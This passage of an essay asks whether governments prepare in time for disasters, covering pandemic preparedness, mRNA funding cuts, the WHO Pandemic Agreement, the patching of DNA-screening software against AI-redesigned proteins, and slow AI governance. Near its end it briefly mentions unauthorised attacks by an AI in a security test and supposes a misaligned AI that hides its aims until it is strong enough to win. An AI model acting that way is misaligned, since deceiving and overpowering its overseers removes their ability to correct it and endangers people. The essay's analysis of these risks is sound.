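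## Whether institutions prepare and act in time

Defences such as air filters have to be in place before a virus arrives. COVID-19 is mainly evidence about how governments improvise once people are dying. In 2020, they committed billions of dollars to vaccines within months of the first deaths. A government can be good at this and still be bad at paying for defences before an emergency.

The COVID-19 response offers mixed evidence on preparation. Public money had paid for the MERS research that made the vaccine so quick to design. But the United States had distributed most of the respirators in its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them, so in the spring of 2020 many nurses had to reuse disposable masks. Months earlier, an index from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins had ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the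 world.

### Preparedness since the pandemic

US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025, saying that mRNA vaccines don't protect people well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. That is partly true of infection since Omicron, but he overlooked their protection against severe illness and how quickly an mRNA factory can switch to a new target. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. The cancellations weaken the design and manufacturing steps of the response chain because companies with fewer contracts get less practice. Moderna could make its first COVID-19 batch in 25 days because it had practiced so much in the preceding years.

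American regulators have also become harder to predict. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) notes that the FDA had refused earlier in the year to review Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine. The agency then reversed that decision, and its advisory panel backed the vaccine unanimously. In August, *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) warned that scepticism about mRNA could still limit the vaccine's impact. A company that can't tell whether a regulator will review its application has less reason to keep a vaccine factory running between pandemics.

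Research has also suffered. The NIH awarded 7,400 fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*. Research has probably shrunk by less than that suggests, because the NIH paid for several years of some projects at once. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes a smaller change at the institute that co-developed Moderna's vaccine. Scientists can infer from the edits which proposals to avoid, even though the edits don't cancel any research.

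The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. This mostly affects detection, because WHO is often among the first outside organisations to hear of an outbreak, as it was in Ituri in May.

Cuts to foreign aid affect vaccine delivery. In *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, writes that donors are cutting aid to fund conventional defence. Britain, for example, is reducing its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for its armed forces. In 2025 Gavi raised just over $9 billion for its next five years, against a target of $11.9 billion. Nishtar has a stake in the subject, but the gaps she lists are real. Health agencies need regular practice exercises, researchers and regulators need a joint plan with manufacturers,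 and nobody has arranged enough money in advance for a large rollout.

Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million to CEPI in September. The money will help with vaccine design and early trials, but it is less than half the listed value of the mRNA projects that Kennedy cancelled. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a policy on high-risk biological research that the White House issued in July. The policy may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't fund any defences.

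### The unfinished pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, nearly three and a half years after deciding to negotiate one. WHO calls it legally binding, but it doesn't bind anyone yet, because countries can't sign it until they have agreed on an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which would speed up detection and the design of vaccines, tests and drugs. Countries would also get fair access to those products.

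Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for finishing the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement. They now aim to finish it in time for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

In September, the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations described a shared view that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush. At the time, Bundibugyo virus was infecting hundreds of people a week in the DRC. The same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing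 Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects had warned about delay.

Poorer countries have a good reason to hold out for firm promises, because they were the last to get COVID-19 vaccines. The talks have picked up. France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, now helps lead them, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. After two weeks of negotiations in November, Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

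### Repairing the software that screens DNA orders

Experts did much better with a narrower problem. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins or dangerous pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that the software could miss harmful proteins that AI had redesigned.

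They treated the problem as a zero-day, asked Microsoft's security staff how companies handle one, and borrowed the methods of computer emergency response teams. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they brought in people from two large DNA suppliers, several makers of screening software, a university and the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS. Jacob Beal, who works for one of the software makers, remembers asking whom they could safely tell.

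The group worked in confidence for ten months, wrote patches and distributed them to DNA suppliers around the world before publishing its findings. The paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025 without the most sensitive data. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want that data have to apply to IBBIS, where a committee checks who they are and how they plan to use it.

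In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says he was surprised by how quickly people from so many organisations came together. The structure of the industry probably helped. A few screening programs protect a large share of DNA orders, so the group needed a few companies to cooperate, and laboratories that order DNA didn't have to install anything. Project Glasswing, by contrast, depended on overloaded volunteers at hundreds of projects.

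The patched programs still missed about 3% of the AI-made variants in the tests, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) concluded that the patched programs are effective against the design tools in wide use today, but they expect better tools to erode that protection. The screening methods that could replace the current ones aren't ready to use. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls it an open question whether screening can keep up.

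The defenders were also lucky. The design tools were open source, so the defenders had no head start on attackers, but nobody is known to have exploited the gap while they worked. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA suppliers, told reporters that "close to zero" people had ever tried to make malicious proteins. A ten-month repair would have failed against the thousands of active criminals who attack software, some of whom can exploit a flaw within four days of its announcement.

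### The law on DNA screening

A patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders, and no federal law requires American companies to screen. The problem has been clear since 2002, when scientists announced they had built a poliovirus from chemicals. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace what followed. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Under President Biden, it made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump's order of May 2025 undid that requirement, and ASPR, in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told readers to wait for a replacement.

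The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it improves on the old one in several ways. Federally funded scientists will have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders with software tested by a government standards institute. The policy also covers laboratory machines that print DNA, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

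Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals don't have to follow the policy, so a supplier that sells only to them can skip screening and charge less than competitors that screen. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and the standards institute has to carry out its duties only if it has the money.

Congress could fix most of this. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require screening by every company selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in 2027. The Commerce Department would then have a year to write the rules, so they would be ready in early 2028 at best, 26 years after the poliovirus experiment.

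Industry lobbying can't easily explain this delay. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds rare agreement between the parties but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. She adds that an American law could also help elsewhere, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

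### Official responses to AI

Governments have taken even longer over some uses of AI. In November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion that began when the best AI systems were just learning to label photographs. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that countries haven't decided whether it will be binding.

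The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was agreed faster but requires less. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

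| Response | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearinghouse for software flaws | June 2026 | In operation by July 2026 | About a month |
| Repair of DNA-screening software | Late 2023 | Patches distributed to suppliers | 10 months of work |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | Annex due in May 2027 | Over 5 years |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Drafting agreed in November 2026 | 13 years |
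| US rules on DNA screening | 2010 | Full effect for federally funded buyers in October 2027 | 17 years |

These responses differ too much for a strict comparison, since a treaty is harder to produce than a patch. But the quick ones needed few people to agree. President Trump could order the clearinghouse alone, and Horvitz could choose his partners. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

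### Why governments underinvest

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the American part of this pattern in their second Knight Institute essay. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act on what the agencies tell them. They argue that decades of added procedures and "veto points", stages where someone can block a decision, have left the US government bad at this. When they wrote in May 2026, Congress hadn't acted even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and audits. They think politicians will find restrictions on AI companies tempting even when resilience would work better, because a president can impose them with little help and the burden falls on the companies.

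Veto points can also protect defences. A federal court blocked Kennedy's attempts to overhaul vaccine policy, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. But Kennedy's department could cancel 22 mRNA projects by itself, while restoring them would require new money and contracts, and scientists willing to come back. A government can stop preparing much more easily than it can start, and preparation has to survive every change of administration.

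Politicians get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. This is a more general reason for inaction than weak American institutions, which don't explain why Britain cut its aid or why delegates in Geneva felt no hurry. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

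The incentive to prepare is weak even for a politician who expects voters to be fair. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. The chance that one starts during a four-year term is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. A president who buys respirators for every vital worker therefore has about a 92% chance of finishing the term with the respirators unused and no benefit to point to. If the threat never arrives, as in 1976, opponents can call the programme a waste.

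Public trust also matters, and the success of the 2020 response earned little of it. The COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, yet five years later a health secretary could cancel mRNA research with little political backlash. Most people whose lives the vaccines saved don't know it, while those who had a bad reaction or lost a job for refusing a dose are well aware of what happened to them. Governments could have avoided some of this anger, but responding fast will always mean asking people to accept something before they are used to it.

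### Waiting for a warning disaster

An optimist can accept all of this and still expect people to act once they have seen a disaster. There is good precedent for this, since the COVID-19 response owed a lot to measures taken after two earlier, smaller disasters. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Less than three years later, Congress had set aside $5.6 billion for countermeasures against such attacks, and in 2006 it created BARDA, which later funded Moderna's trials. The West African Ebola epidemic led governments and charities to launch CEPI in 2017, and CEPI paid for Moderna's first batch.

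COVID-19 killed far more people than anthrax or Ebola, but the United States has since cut some of the defences that worked best. One possible reason is that anthrax and Ebola frightened Americans without dividing them, whereas almost everyone had to live with the COVID-19 measures, and many hated them. If that is right, a bigger disaster won't necessarily lead to better preparation.

Disasters can also produce bad laws. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress later passed a much narrower version. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that a deliberate pandemic would almost certainly lead to draconian restrictions on research, some of which would presumably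 hinder scientists working on vaccines.

In software, a frightening demonstration has prompted some of the action that a disaster would. The US government set up its clearinghouse within months of seeing what Mythos Preview could do.

A warning helps only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from and the next comes late enough for people to build defenses. Cyberattacks often meet both conditions, because they vary in size and a hospital can learn from an attack on another hospital. But the time between the first disaster and the next is shrinking, and Amodei's complaint about the speed of politics applies here too. Congress took almost three years to respond to the anthrax letters, while an adaptation buffer may last eight months.

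In biology, fewer incidents are large enough to serve as warnings without being catastrophic. If a new disease has an R of 0.9 and nobody responds, each person infected at the start leads to an outbreak of about ten people. If R is 1.5, the disease can infect more than half the population. A fairly small difference in the pathogen therefore separates a barely noticed outbreak from a catastrophe. Medium-sized outbreaks happen mostly because people bring R down partway through, as they did in West Africa.

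The first disaster is too large if it stops the response chain from working, which could happen long before it threatened everyone's survival. Countries had reported about 1.6 million COVID-19 deaths by the time mass vaccination began in December 2020, and many more deaths went unrecorded. If the virus had spread in the same way but killed 20 times as many of the people it infected, the reported toll would have been about 32 million. In practice, people would have been far more careful, which would have saved some of them. But the nurses, lorry drivers and factory workers needed to make and deliver a vaccine would have faced the same danger, and many might reasonably have stayed at home.

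A misaligned AI might give a few early warnings, and the unauthorised attacks in this year's security test look like an example. Nobody was hurt, and governments had time to think. The Paris Call followed a few months later but set no deadlines. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give no such warning.

Some defences also have to be in place before the first disaster, however small it is. Congress could probably pass one of the already written DNA screening bills within weeks of an attack with synthetic DNA, but the attacker would have bought the DNA before then.
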